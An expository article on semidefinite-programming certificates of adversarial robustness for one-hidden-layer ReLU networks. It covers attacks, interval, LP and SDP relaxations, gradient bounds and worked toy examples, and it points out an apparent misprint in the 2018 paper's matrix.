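# Semidefinite certificates of robustness for networks with one hidden layer, and their use in training

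## Adversarial examples, worst-case loss and what a certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change to an input, within a stated limit, can alter a classifier's answer. Researchers began to look for such proofs because neural networks that classify images very accurately also make gross errors on images that differ imperceptibly from ordinary ones. An input altered slightly to cause an error is called an adversarial example. Sharan (2025) gives a standard illustration in *CSCI 699*, a university course on trustworthy machine learning. A network correctly labels a photograph of a pig with 90% confidence, but after someone adds a little carefully chosen noise, it labels the photograph an airplane with 99.9% confidence.

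*Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses semidefinite programming, a branch of convex optimisation, to compute certificates for small networks, and then trains networks to improve their certificates. For one of these trained networks, which recognises handwritten digits, the paper proves that no attack within the chosen limit can raise the test error above 35%.

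### The attacker and the error measures

A classifier computes a score $f^i(x)$ for each class $i$ and picks the class with the highest score. For an input $x$ whose correct class is $y$, the margin of an incorrect class $i$ is $f^i(x) - f^y(x)$, the incorrect score minus the correct one. A positive margin is therefore an error. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)

The attacker receives $x$ and may change each of its features, which for an image means each pixel value, by at most $\epsilon$. The altered input $\tilde{x}$ must lie in the box

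$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{\tilde{x} : |\tilde{x}_j - x_j| \le \epsilon \text{ for every feature } j\}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single feature, and an ℓ∞ limit caps that change. The limit approximates "imperceptible", which is hard to define. It leaves out attacks such as adversarial patches, which visibly alter a small area of an image, as the German institute appliedAI points out in a review. The attacker knows the network completely, including its weights.

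The worst-case margin is the largest margin that the attacker can reach:

$$m^*(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in B_\epsilon(x)} \; \max_{i \ne y} \; \bigl(f^i(\tilde{x}) - f^y(\tilde{x})\bigr).$$

The worst-case loss on that input is 1 if $m^*(x)$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Averaged over a test set, it gives the worst-case error: the share of test inputs on which some permitted perturbation causes a mistake. (Training replaces the 0-or-1 count with a smoother loss, but the maximum over the box stays.)

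Computing $m^*(x)$ exactly takes too much computation for a network of realistic size, so in practice people bound it from below and above. An attack gives a lower bound. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at $x$ or at a random point in the box. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and puts any pixel that has left the box back on its edge. It repeats this some tens of times. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of full size $\epsilon$. Any point an attack reaches lies in the box, so its margin cannot exceed $m^*(x)$. A successful attack proves that the network can fail on that input, but a failed one proves nothing because a better attack might succeed. The attack error, the share of test inputs that a particular attack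 gets misclassified, is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error.

A relaxation gives an upper bound on $m^*(x)$. It replaces the set of permitted perturbations with a larger set that contains it, chosen so that the maximum is easy to compute. If this maximum is negative, no permitted perturbation works and the input is certified. If it is positive, the result is inconclusive, because there may be a real adversarial example or the maximum may be at a point that no attacker could produce. The course notes *Lecture 13* (2019) describe three possible answers, "yes", "no" and "maybe", of which only "yes" counts as certified. The certified error is the share of test inputs without a proof, and it is an upper bound on the worst-case error.

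An invented test set of 1,000 images shows how the measures fit together.

| Group of images | Images | Clean error | Attack error | Worst-case error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any perturbation | 40 | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| PGD finds a perturbation that works | 110 | – | counts | counts | counts |
| PGD fails, but there is no proof | 150 | – | – | unknown | counts |
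| Proof of robustness | 700 | – | – | – | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 4% | 15% | 15% to 30% | 30% |

Only the 150 images in the third row are unresolved. A stronger attack would move some of them up a row, and a tighter relaxation would move some down. Without one or the other, we can't tell how many belong in the rows above and below.

The guarantee also holds only for the particular images, network and $\epsilon$ that were checked. It normally assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, whereas computers round their results. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary may succeed or fail depending on the numerical details of how a machine runs the network.

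### Why training should push down an upper bound

The obvious defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the images during training and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. This minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang argue that this is the wrong bound to minimise.

Suppose two settings of a network's weights, A and B, both have a true worst-case error of 40%. The training attack finds errors on 35% of the images under A but only 5% under B, where the loss surface is so jagged that its gradient is a poor guide to where the loss is high. Training to minimise the attack error moves the weights towards B because the attack is weak there. The attack error is a lower bound on the true error, and a loose lower bound makes a network look better than it is. Now suppose a certificate gives upper bounds of 45% for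 A and 90% for B. Training to minimise the upper bound moves the weights towards A, because a loose upper bound makes a network look worse than it is. The true error at the end of training is also no higher than the upper bound.

Real networks can behave much like setting B. Sharan reports results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with perturbations limited to 8 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. An ordinary network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD. A network trained against FGSM classified 95.1% correctly under FGSM, more than its 90.3% on clean images, but 0% under PGD.

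By 2018, several published defences that had looked sound against the attacks of the day had failed against stronger ones. Raghunathan and colleagues cite adversarial training against FGSM and defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs. Some heuristic defences held up better. In Sharan's figures, training against PGD gave 45.8% accuracy under PGD. A larger digit classifier that Madry and colleagues trained in this way had a worst error of 11% across the attacks tried on it, at $\epsilon = 0.3$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Those networks may well be about as robust as they look, but there was no proof of it.

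The argument for upper bounds establishes the direction of the error but little about its size. A very loose bound also drives training away from networks that are robust but hard to certify, and appliedAI notes that adding such a bound to the loss lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### One hidden layer, and the cost of exact answers

The networks in question have the form

$$f(x) = V\,\sigma(Wx).$$

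The matrix $W$ turns the $d$ input features into $m$ numbers, one for each hidden unit. The function $\sigma$ acts on each of these numbers separately, and the matrix $V$ combines the results into one score per class. Many papers call a network with one hidden layer a two-layer network, because they count $W$ and $V$. The usual choice of $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The 2018 experiments used 500 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each.

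With ReLUs, each hidden unit is either on (its input is positive) or off. Once the on/off pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function and the worst perturbation is easy to find. But a network with $m$ hidden units can have up to $2^m$ patterns. Exact verification searches through them, and in 2018 this could take several hours or longer for a single input, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units. Using exact verification in training would have required this search at every step, which was infeasible.

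Exact methods have since improved a great deal. The leading ones use branch and bound: they split an undecided ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case, bound each case with a relaxation, and split again wherever the bound is inconclusive (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*). Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the program α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases on networks with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, within 20 seconds each. It also settled 129 of 200 harder cases on image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues still called verification an open problem in 2026.

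### Interval bounds and the LP certificate

Interval arithmetic is the relaxation that requires the least computation. If every pixel can change by up to $\epsilon$, the input to hidden unit $j$ can change by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in row $j$ of $W$. This gives each unit an input range $[L_j, U_j]$, which is exact for that unit alone when the network has one hidden layer. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the unit's output range. The bound on a margin uses the top of the output range for every unit that contributes positively and the bottom for every unit that contributes negatively.

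This ignores the fact that all the units receive the same image. For example, suppose a toy network has a single input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two identical hidden units, and the margin is the first unit's output minus the second's. The true margin is always 0, but each output ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval bound is 1 − 0 = 1.

The LP certificate does better by keeping part of the connection. (LP stands for linear program: the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints.) The graph of the ReLU is a bent line, and over a range $[L, U]$ with $L < 0 < U$ the smallest convex shape around it is a triangle. If $z$ is the input to the unit and $h$ its output, the triangle is

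$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{U}{U - L}\,(z - L).$$

Units whose input range does not cross zero are linear on that range and need no relaxation. In the toy network, the first output is now at most $(x+1)/2$ and the second at least $\max(0, x)$. The difference between these bounds is largest at $x = 0$, where it is 1/2. This is half the interval bound but still above the true maximum, because the triangle relaxation allows two units with the same input to have different outputs.

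An LP certificate needs a separate linear program for every input and every incorrect class. Kolter and Wong developed a way to train networks against LP bounds at about the same time as the semidefinite work. *Lecture 13* reports that even the best LP that relaxes each layer separately gives quite loose bounds on MNIST, which is one reason to want a relaxation that also tracks how units vary together.

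### Semidefinite programs and weak duality

A symmetric matrix $P$ is positive semidefinite, written $P \succeq 0$, if there are vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ such that $P_{ij} = a_i \cdot a_j$. Equivalently, none of its eigenvalues is negative. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the vectors, and the other entries measure how far each pair points the same way. If the vectors have only one component, they are ordinary numbers $y_i$, and $P_{ij} = y_i y_j$ has rank one. The positive semidefinite matrices include every matrix of this form, along with many that can't be written as products of numbers in this way.

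A semidefinite program (SDP) maximises a linear function of the entries of a matrix $P$, subject to linear constraints and the condition $P \succeq 0$. Algorithms can solve it in polynomial time, though more slowly than a linear program. Here it is used to relax problems that contain products of unknowns, which are hard in general. Replacing each product $y_i y_j$ with the entry $P_{ij}$ makes everything linear except the condition that $P$ have rank one, which the relaxation drops. For example, the maximum of $-y_1y_2 - y_1y_3 - y_2y_3$ over three numbers between −1 and 1 is 1, reached when two of the numbers are 1 and the third is −1. The semidefinite version replaces the numbers with vectors of length at most 1, and their products with inner products. Three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise inner products of −1/2, which gives a total of 3/2. The relaxed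 maximum is a valid upper bound, but it is 50% larger than the true maximum.

There is a practical snag. A solver that stops early on a maximisation holds a value below the relaxed maximum, and such a value certifies nothing. Weak duality gets round this. Every semidefinite program (the primal) has a companion minimisation (the dual) over a new set of variables $c$, and the dual value at any permitted $c$ is at least the primal maximum. In the example, the squared length of $a_1 + a_2 + a_3$ cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

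$$-a_1\cdot a_2 - a_1\cdot a_3 - a_2\cdot a_3 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}|a_1|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}|a_2|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}|a_3|^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

The three coefficients of 1/2 on the right are the dual variables. Coefficients of 1 would also give a correct proof, but of the weaker bound 3. A poor choice of $c$ therefore loosens the bound without making it invalid. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang write the dual in a form that permits every choice of $c$, so $c$ can be trained together with the network's weights, with a valid bound at each step.

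## Bounding the worst-case margin by the size of the gradient

Semidefinite programs can bound sums of products of unknowns, but the worst-case margin of a ReLU network is not such a sum. Raghunathan and colleagues get a problem of that form by asking how steeply the margin can rise. If the margin starts at −2 and no permitted perturbation can raise it by more than 1.5, the image is safe.

From here on, $f(x)$ stands for the margin of one incorrect class over the correct one. Certifying an image requires a negative upper bound on the worst-case margin for every incorrect class.

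### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier has the margin $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds the weights of the incorrect class minus those of the correct class. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $w \cdot \delta$, the sum of the terms $w_j\delta_j$. The attacker therefore does best to move every feature by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where $w_j$ is positive and downwards where it is negative. The margin then rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is the ℓ1 norm of $w$, written $\|w\|_1$, so

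$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in B_\epsilon(x)} f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) + \epsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The bound follows from Hölder's inequality, which gives $w \cdot \delta \le \|w\|_1 \|\delta\|_\infty$. The attacker can reach equality here, so the bound is exact. It also shows why tiny changes matter in high dimensions. With 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker can raise the margin by only 0.001 per pixel on average, but by 0.78 in total.

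### Why the gradient at the image is not enough

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ of a neural network lists its rate of change with respect to each feature and gives a linear approximation near $x$. Replacing $w$ with this gradient gives the estimate $f(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$ of the worst-case margin. FGSM would be the optimal attack if the approximation were exact, but it usually isn't, and the estimate can fall below the true worst case.

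A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show this:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At $x = (-1, 0)$ both units receive −1, so both are off and the gradient is zero. Under the linear approximation, no perturbation changes $f$. But with $\epsilon = 1$ the attacker can move the input to $(0, 1)$, where the first unit receives 1 and $f$ rises from 0 to 1.

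Training against the approximation can make the approximation less accurate, because it can push the weights towards a loss surface that curves sharply around the training images, as in setting B earlier, instead of towards robustness. This is known as gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared an ordinary version of Inception v3, a large image classifier, with one trained against a single-step attack. The cosine similarity between the perturbations produced by single-step and multi-step attacks (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the other. The second network's gradient had become a poorer guide to where the loss was high. Its loss surface had not simply gone flat, since its gradients were larger on average, 0.17 against 0.10.

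The problem persists in recent single-step training. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined a network trained with FGSM perturbations of size 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although the smaller perturbation should be the weaker attack. The network had learned to resist steps of particular lengths. Their method avoids the collapse by adapting the step length to the curvature of the loss, but it still gives only the error under an attack.

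Although a small gradient at $x$ proves nothing about the rest of the box, penalising the gradient at clean images can still produce networks that are hard to attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, added the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient to the training objective of an image classifier with smooth activation functions. The classifier kept 51.6% accuracy under a strong suite of attacks at $\epsilon = 4/255$, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. The result depended heavily on the activation function. On another architecture, the same penalty gave 30.0% with a smooth activation and 6.8% with ReLUs.

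### Integrating the gradient along the path

The remedy is to use the gradient at every point between $x$ and the perturbed input $\tilde{x}$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$f(\tilde{x}) = f(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla f\bigl(x + \tau(\tilde{x} - x)\bigr) \cdot (\tilde{x} - x)\, d\tau.$$

This is an equation, with no approximation in it. As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x + \tau(\tilde{x} - x)$ travels in a straight line from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ and never leaves the box. Hölder's inequality applies at each point of the line: the integrand is at most $\epsilon$ times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient there. An average can't exceed the largest value, so

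$$f(\tilde{x}) \le f(x) + \epsilon \max_{z \in B_\epsilon(x)} \|\nabla f(z)\|_1.$$

In the two-unit network, the gradient is zero on the first half of the path from $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. On the second half, the first unit is on and the gradient is $(1,1)$, so $f$ rises at a rate of 2. Integrating over the whole path gives 1, the true rise in $f$. The bound is 2 because it uses the largest gradient norm in the box.

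ReLU networks may have no gradient at inputs where a hidden unit receives exactly zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove that gradient norms still give the right limit on how fast the function can change if each such point is assigned the gradients found arbitrarily close to it and their weighted averages. Software can return a slope outside this set. For example, the function $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ and has slope 1 everywhere, but PyTorch takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0 and so returns a slope of 2 at $x = 0$.

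The argument is slightly older than the semidefinite work. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) used the same integral to work out how far an attacker must move an input to change the classifier's answer. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, they bounded the gradient over a ball around each input, with a limit on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm (its straight-line length).

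Finding the largest gradient exactly remains difficult. The largest gradient norm over all inputs is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing this constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, including for ℓ∞ perturbations, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such network. Even within one small box of inputs, Jordan and Dimakis needed 69 seconds on average to find the exact maximum for networks with three hidden layers of only 20 units each.

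### The quadratic problem for one hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the margin is $f(x) = v \cdot \sigma(Wx)$, where $v$ is the row of $V$ for the incorrect class minus the row for the correct class. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla f(z) = W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, \sigma'(Wz) = A\,\sigma'(Wz), \qquad A = W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v).$$

Column $j$ of $A$ is the $j$-th row of $W$ multiplied by $v_j$, which is what hidden unit $j$ adds to the gradient when it is on. The vector $\sigma'(Wz)$ has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for the others, so the gradient is the sum of the columns for the units that are on.

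The point $z$ appears only in $\sigma'(Wz)$. Raghunathan and colleagues replace this vector with free numbers $s_1, \dots, s_m$ between 0 and 1. Every real activation pattern is among the choices of $s$, so the maximum can only go up. (The derivative of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation, never exceeds 1/4, so for sigmoid networks the resulting term shrinks by a factor of four.)

The ℓ1 norm can also become a maximum. For any vector $u$, $\|u\|_1$ is the largest value of $t \cdot u$ over vectors $t$ with entries between −1 and 1, because the best $t$ copies the signs of $u$. The result is

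$$f(\tilde{x}) \;\le\; f(x) + \epsilon \max_{z \in B_\epsilon(x)} \|\nabla f(z)\|_1 \;\le\; f(x) + \epsilon \max_{\substack{t \in [-1,1]^d \\ s \in [0,1]^m}} t^\top A s.$$

The last maximum is the quadratic problem. Its objective is a sum of products $t_i A_{ij} s_j$, the form required for a semidefinite relaxation. With a second hidden layer, the gradient would contain products of activation derivatives, so the objective would no longer be quadratic.

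In the two-unit network, $v = (1, 1)$ and

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|As\|_1 = |s_1 + s_2| + |s_1 - s_2| = 2\max(s_1, s_2).$$

The maximum is 2, so at $x = 0$, where $f(x) = 0$, the bound is $2\epsilon$. This equals the true worst case, which the attacker reaches by setting $x_1 = \epsilon$. The two units then add up to $(\epsilon + x_2) + (\epsilon - x_2) = 2\epsilon$, whatever $x_2$ is. Interval arithmetic gives $4\epsilon$, because it allows both units to reach $2\epsilon$ at once. The semidefinite relaxation of the quadratic problem raises the bound to about $2.41\epsilon$.

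Larger cases are hard to solve. The best $t$ is easy to find for a fixed $s$, and vice versa, but alternating between the two can stop below the overall maximum, and a value below the maximum certifies nothing. Because the objective is linear in each variable, some optimal solution has every $t_i$ at −1 or 1 and every $s_j$ at 0 or 1. That still leaves $2^m$ choices of $s$ to try, as many as in exact verification.

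The problem closely resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a set of linked points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If each point gets the number 1 or −1 according to its group, a link runs between the groups when the product of its two numbers is −1, so MAXCUT also maximises a sum of products over the corners of a cube. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) prove in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* that the quadratic problem is MAXSNP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it to within an arbitrarily small percentage. The quadratic problem is still preferable to the original one, because MAXCUT has a well-known semidefinite relaxation with a guaranteed accuracy.

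### Where the bound loses accuracy

The table follows the bounds on the two-unit network and on the earlier toy network with two identical hidden units.

| Network and input | ε | True worst case | Bound from the largest gradient in the box | Bound from the quadratic problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-unit network at (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two-unit network at (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two-unit network at (−1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
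| Identical units at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the bound is loose because it uses the gradient's maximum size over the box. It treats the whole path as equally steep as the steepest point in the box, but the path is flat for half its length. In other networks, the steepest point may not lie on the attacker's path.

The fourth row shows the effect of activation patterns that no input produces. Two identical units always switch on together and cancel, but the quadratic problem can set $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$. Such patterns may loosen the bound only modestly in ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks on MNIST and measured how steep the score for one digit could be. With 8 and 16 hidden units they could try every pattern, and the maxima were 134.76 and 175.24. The steepest gradients among 200,000 random inputs had the same norms, so impossible patterns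 did not raise the maxima. With 256 units they could not try every pattern, but sampling found a gradient norm of 307, and a semidefinite relaxation gave an upper bound of 425 on the quadratic problem. Impossible patterns and the relaxation together therefore added at most 38%.

Those measurements compare gradients over the whole input space, so they leave out the loss in the third row, which arises because the quadratic problem does not depend on $x$. No perturbation of size 0.4 from $(-1, 0)$ can switch on either unit, but the bound still allows for the steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

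This loss can be severe for an ideal robust classifier. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that such a classifier is nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes, and that a global bound on the gradient reflects only the transitions. Suppose the margin is −1 at an image, stays there until the perturbation reaches 0.25, and then climbs with a gradient norm of 20. The true limit is $\epsilon = 0.30$, but the global bound certifies the image only below $1/20 = 0.05$. In their experiments, local bounds on the gradient were up to eight times smaller than global ones. Part of that reduction came from bounding the difference between two class scores directly instead of each score separately.

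In return, dropping $x$ greatly reduces the computation. The matrix $A$ depends only on the weights and the two classes, and swapping the classes only flips its sign, so a classifier for the ten digits needs 45 bounds, one for each pair. Bounding the gradient around each of the 10,000 MNIST test images would take 90,000 calculations, one for each image and incorrect class. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about ten minutes per pair of classes, or eight hours per network, to solve the semidefinite versions. After that, certifying an image requires only running the network once and comparing each margin with $\epsilon$ times the stored bound.

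On their adversarially trained network, PGD at $\epsilon = 0.1$ caused errors on only 11% of test images, but the certified error was far higher. The semidefinite relaxation accounts for some of that gap, and PGD may have missed some errors, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from ignoring $x$. Still, a gap is what one would expect if adversarial training had made the network smooth around the data but left it free to be steep elsewhere.

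## The semidefinite relaxation and how loose it is

The quadratic problem is to find the largest value of $t^\top A s$, where $t$ holds the signs of the gradient's entries and $s$ records which hidden units are on. Raghunathan and colleagues relax it to a semidefinite program, following the well-known relaxation of MAXCUT. The relaxed maximum can exceed the maximum of the quadratic problem, but always by less than 78%, for any network.

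### Lifting the problem to a matrix

The entries of $t$ run from −1 to 1, whereas those of $s$ run from 0 to 1. The first step gives both the same range. From here on, $s_j$ runs from −1 (unit off) to 1 (unit on), so the earlier value is $(1 + s_j)/2$ and the quadratic problem becomes

$$\max_{t \in [-1,1]^d,\; s \in [-1,1]^m} \tfrac{1}{2}\, t^\top A(\mathbf{1} + s),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of $m$ ones. Multiplying out gives two parts. The part $\frac12 t^\top A s$ is a sum of products of two unknowns, as a semidefinite relaxation requires. The part $\frac12 t^\top A\mathbf{1}$ contains the unknowns $t_i$ singly. (The vector $A\mathbf{1}$ is the gradient with every hidden unit on.) To turn these single unknowns into products as well, the paper puts a constant at the head of the list of unknowns:

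$$y = (1, t, s).$$

Now $t_i$ is the product of the first entry of $y$ and a later one. A symmetric matrix $M$ collects the coefficients of all the products:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & (A\mathbf{1})^\top & 0 \\ A\mathbf{1} & 0 & A \\ 0 & A^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\, t^\top A(\mathbf{1} + s) = \tfrac{1}{4}\, y^\top M y.$$

The factor falls from 1/2 to 1/4 because $M$ is symmetric and so counts every product twice. In the two-unit network of the earlier examples, $A\mathbf{1} = (2, 0)$ and

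$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The number $y^\top M y$ is also the sum of $M_{ij}\,y_i y_j$ over all pairs of entries, written $\langle M, yy^\top \rangle$. The matrix $yy^\top$ is positive semidefinite, has rank one, and has the squares $y_j^2 \le 1$ on its diagonal. The relaxation drops the rank condition and allows any matrix $P$ that meets the other two:

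$$f(\tilde{x}) \;\le\; f(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{4} \max_{P \succeq 0,\; P_{jj} \le 1} \langle M, P \rangle.$$

Of these changes, only dropping the rank condition can raise the maximum. The program allows the first entry of $y$ to be −1 instead of 1, but this has no effect because $y$ and $-y$ give the same matrix $yy^\top$. Wang and colleagues require the diagonal entries of $P$ to equal exactly 1, which does not change the maximum either. Raising a diagonal entry to 1 keeps $P$ positive semidefinite, and it leaves the objective unchanged because the diagonal of $M$ is zero.

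For a network with 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, $P$ has 1,285 rows and about 826,000 distinct entries. Raghunathan and colleagues solve the program through its dual.

With more than two classes, each pair of classes $i$ and $j$ has its own matrix $M^{ij}$, built from the difference $V_i - V_j$ between their rows of output weights. Each pair therefore has its own limit on how steeply the margin can rise. Suppose the two incorrect classes in a three-class problem have margins of −3 and −0.5, with slope limits of 12 and 4. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the bounds are −1.8 and −0.1. Both are negative, so the image is safe. The first bound stays negative for any $\epsilon$ below 0.25, but the image can be certified only for $\epsilon$ below 0.125, where the second bound reaches zero.

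### The misprinted matrix

The formula for $M$ printed in the 2018 paper has the constant in the wrong place. Its first row is $(0,\; 0,\; \mathbf{1}^\top A)$, which couples the 1 to $s$ instead of to $t$. This contradicts the paper's preceding step, which applies the shift to $s$. The printed matrix gives the objective $\frac12(\mathbf{1} + t)^\top A s$. In effect, this allows each hidden unit to contribute with either sign and restricts the signs in $t$ to the range from 0 to 1.

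One hidden unit is enough to show the damage. Take $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, so that $W = (1, -1)$ and $v = 1$. When the unit is on, the gradient is $(1, -1)$, with an ℓ1 norm of 2. From $x = (0, 0)$, an attacker who moves the input to $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ raises $f$ by $2\epsilon$. The two versions of the objective are

$$\text{correct: } \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1 - t_2)(1 + s), \qquad \text{as printed: } \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1 - t_2)\,s.$$

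The correct version reaches 2, at $t = (1, -1)$ and $s = 1$. The printed version reaches only 1, because the two entries in $\mathbf{1}^\top A$ cancel, and its semidefinite relaxation also gives 1. The resulting "bound" of $\epsilon$ is half the true rise, so a certificate based on it could be false.

A test can easily miss this mistake. In the two-unit network, $A$ is symmetric, and the correct and printed matrices give the same value. When Wang and colleagues compare this program with their own, they state it with the constant coupled to $t$, and implementations should do the same. The error in the printed formula is not evidence that the original experiments used the wrong matrix.

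### The two-unit network in vectors

By the definition of a positive semidefinite matrix, the entries of $P$ are inner products of vectors. Write $e$ for the vector that replaces the constant 1, $p_i$ for the one that replaces $t_i$, and $q_j$ for the one that replaces $s_j$. All can have length 1, and the relaxed objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\; p_i \cdot (e + q_j).$$

For given $e$ and $q_j$, each $p_i$ should point in the direction of the sum that it multiplies. The objective then becomes a sum of lengths, one for each input feature. For the two-unit network it is

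$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|2e + q_1 + q_2\bigr| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|q_1 - q_2\bigr|.$$

With ordinary numbers, $e = 1$ and each $q_j$ is 1 or −1. If both units are on, the first term is 2 and the second is 0. If only one is on, each term is 1. The total is 2 in either case, and making one term larger makes the other smaller.

Vectors allow a compromise in which $q_1$ and $q_2$ are at right angles in a plane, with $e$ halfway between them. The first term is then $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.707$ and the second is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, for a total of $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.414$. No other unit vectors give a larger total, because $|2e + q_1 + q_2|$ is at most $2 + |q_1 + q_2|$, and the identity $|q_1 + q_2|^2 + |q_1 - q_2|^2 = 4$ limits $|q_1 + q_2| + |q_1 - q_2|$ to $2\sqrt{2}$.

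This solution corresponds to no real activation pattern. The inner product of $e$ and $q_1$ is 0.707, which would put the first unit 85% of the way from off to on. The inner product of $e$ and $p_2$ is 0, so the sign $t_2$ appears to be zero, yet the entry for the product of $t_2$ and $s_1$ is 0.707. The rank condition would have ruled this out, because in a rank-one matrix that product would have to be zero too.

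At $x = (0, 0)$, the semidefinite bound is therefore $2.414\epsilon$, compared with a true worst case of $2\epsilon$. The excess is 21%.

### Bounds from the size of the weights

Far less computation gives a bound based on the size of the weights. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ is the most by which $W$ can stretch a vector, measured in ordinary straight-line length. The spectral bound follows in three steps:

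$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x) \;\le\; \|v\|_2\, \bigl\|\sigma(W\tilde{x}) - \sigma(Wx)\bigr\|_2 \;\le\; \|v\|_2\, \bigl\|W(\tilde{x} - x)\bigr\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon\sqrt{d}\; \|W\|_2\, \|v\|_2.$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. The third holds because a perturbation of $\epsilon$ in each of $d$ features has Euclidean length $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$.

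The Frobenius bound replaces $\|W\|_2$ with the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This norm is at least as large as the spectral norm, so the bound is valid but weaker. Raghunathan and colleagues include it because weight decay, a common training penalty, keeps the Frobenius norm small.

In the two-unit network, $\|W\|_2 = \sqrt{2}$, $\|W\|_F = 2$ and $\|v\|_2 = \sqrt{2}$.

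| Method | Bound on the rise in $f$ at (0, 0) |
|---|---|
| True worst case | 2ε |
| Quadratic problem | 2ε |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.414ε |
| Spectral bound | 2.828ε |
| Frobenius bound | 4ε |
| Interval arithmetic | 4ε |

The semidefinite bound is never looser than the spectral one. Set $\sigma_j = (e + q_j)/2$, which has length at most 1. The relaxed objective is then the sum of $W_{ji}\; p_i \cdot (v_j \sigma_j)$ over all features and units, and by the definition of the spectral norm and Cauchy–Schwarz,

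$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ji}\; p_i \cdot (v_j\sigma_j) \;\le\; \|W\|_2 \sqrt{\sum_i |p_i|^2}\, \sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2 |\sigma_j|^2} \;\le\; \|W\|_2\, \sqrt{d}\; \|v\|_2.$$

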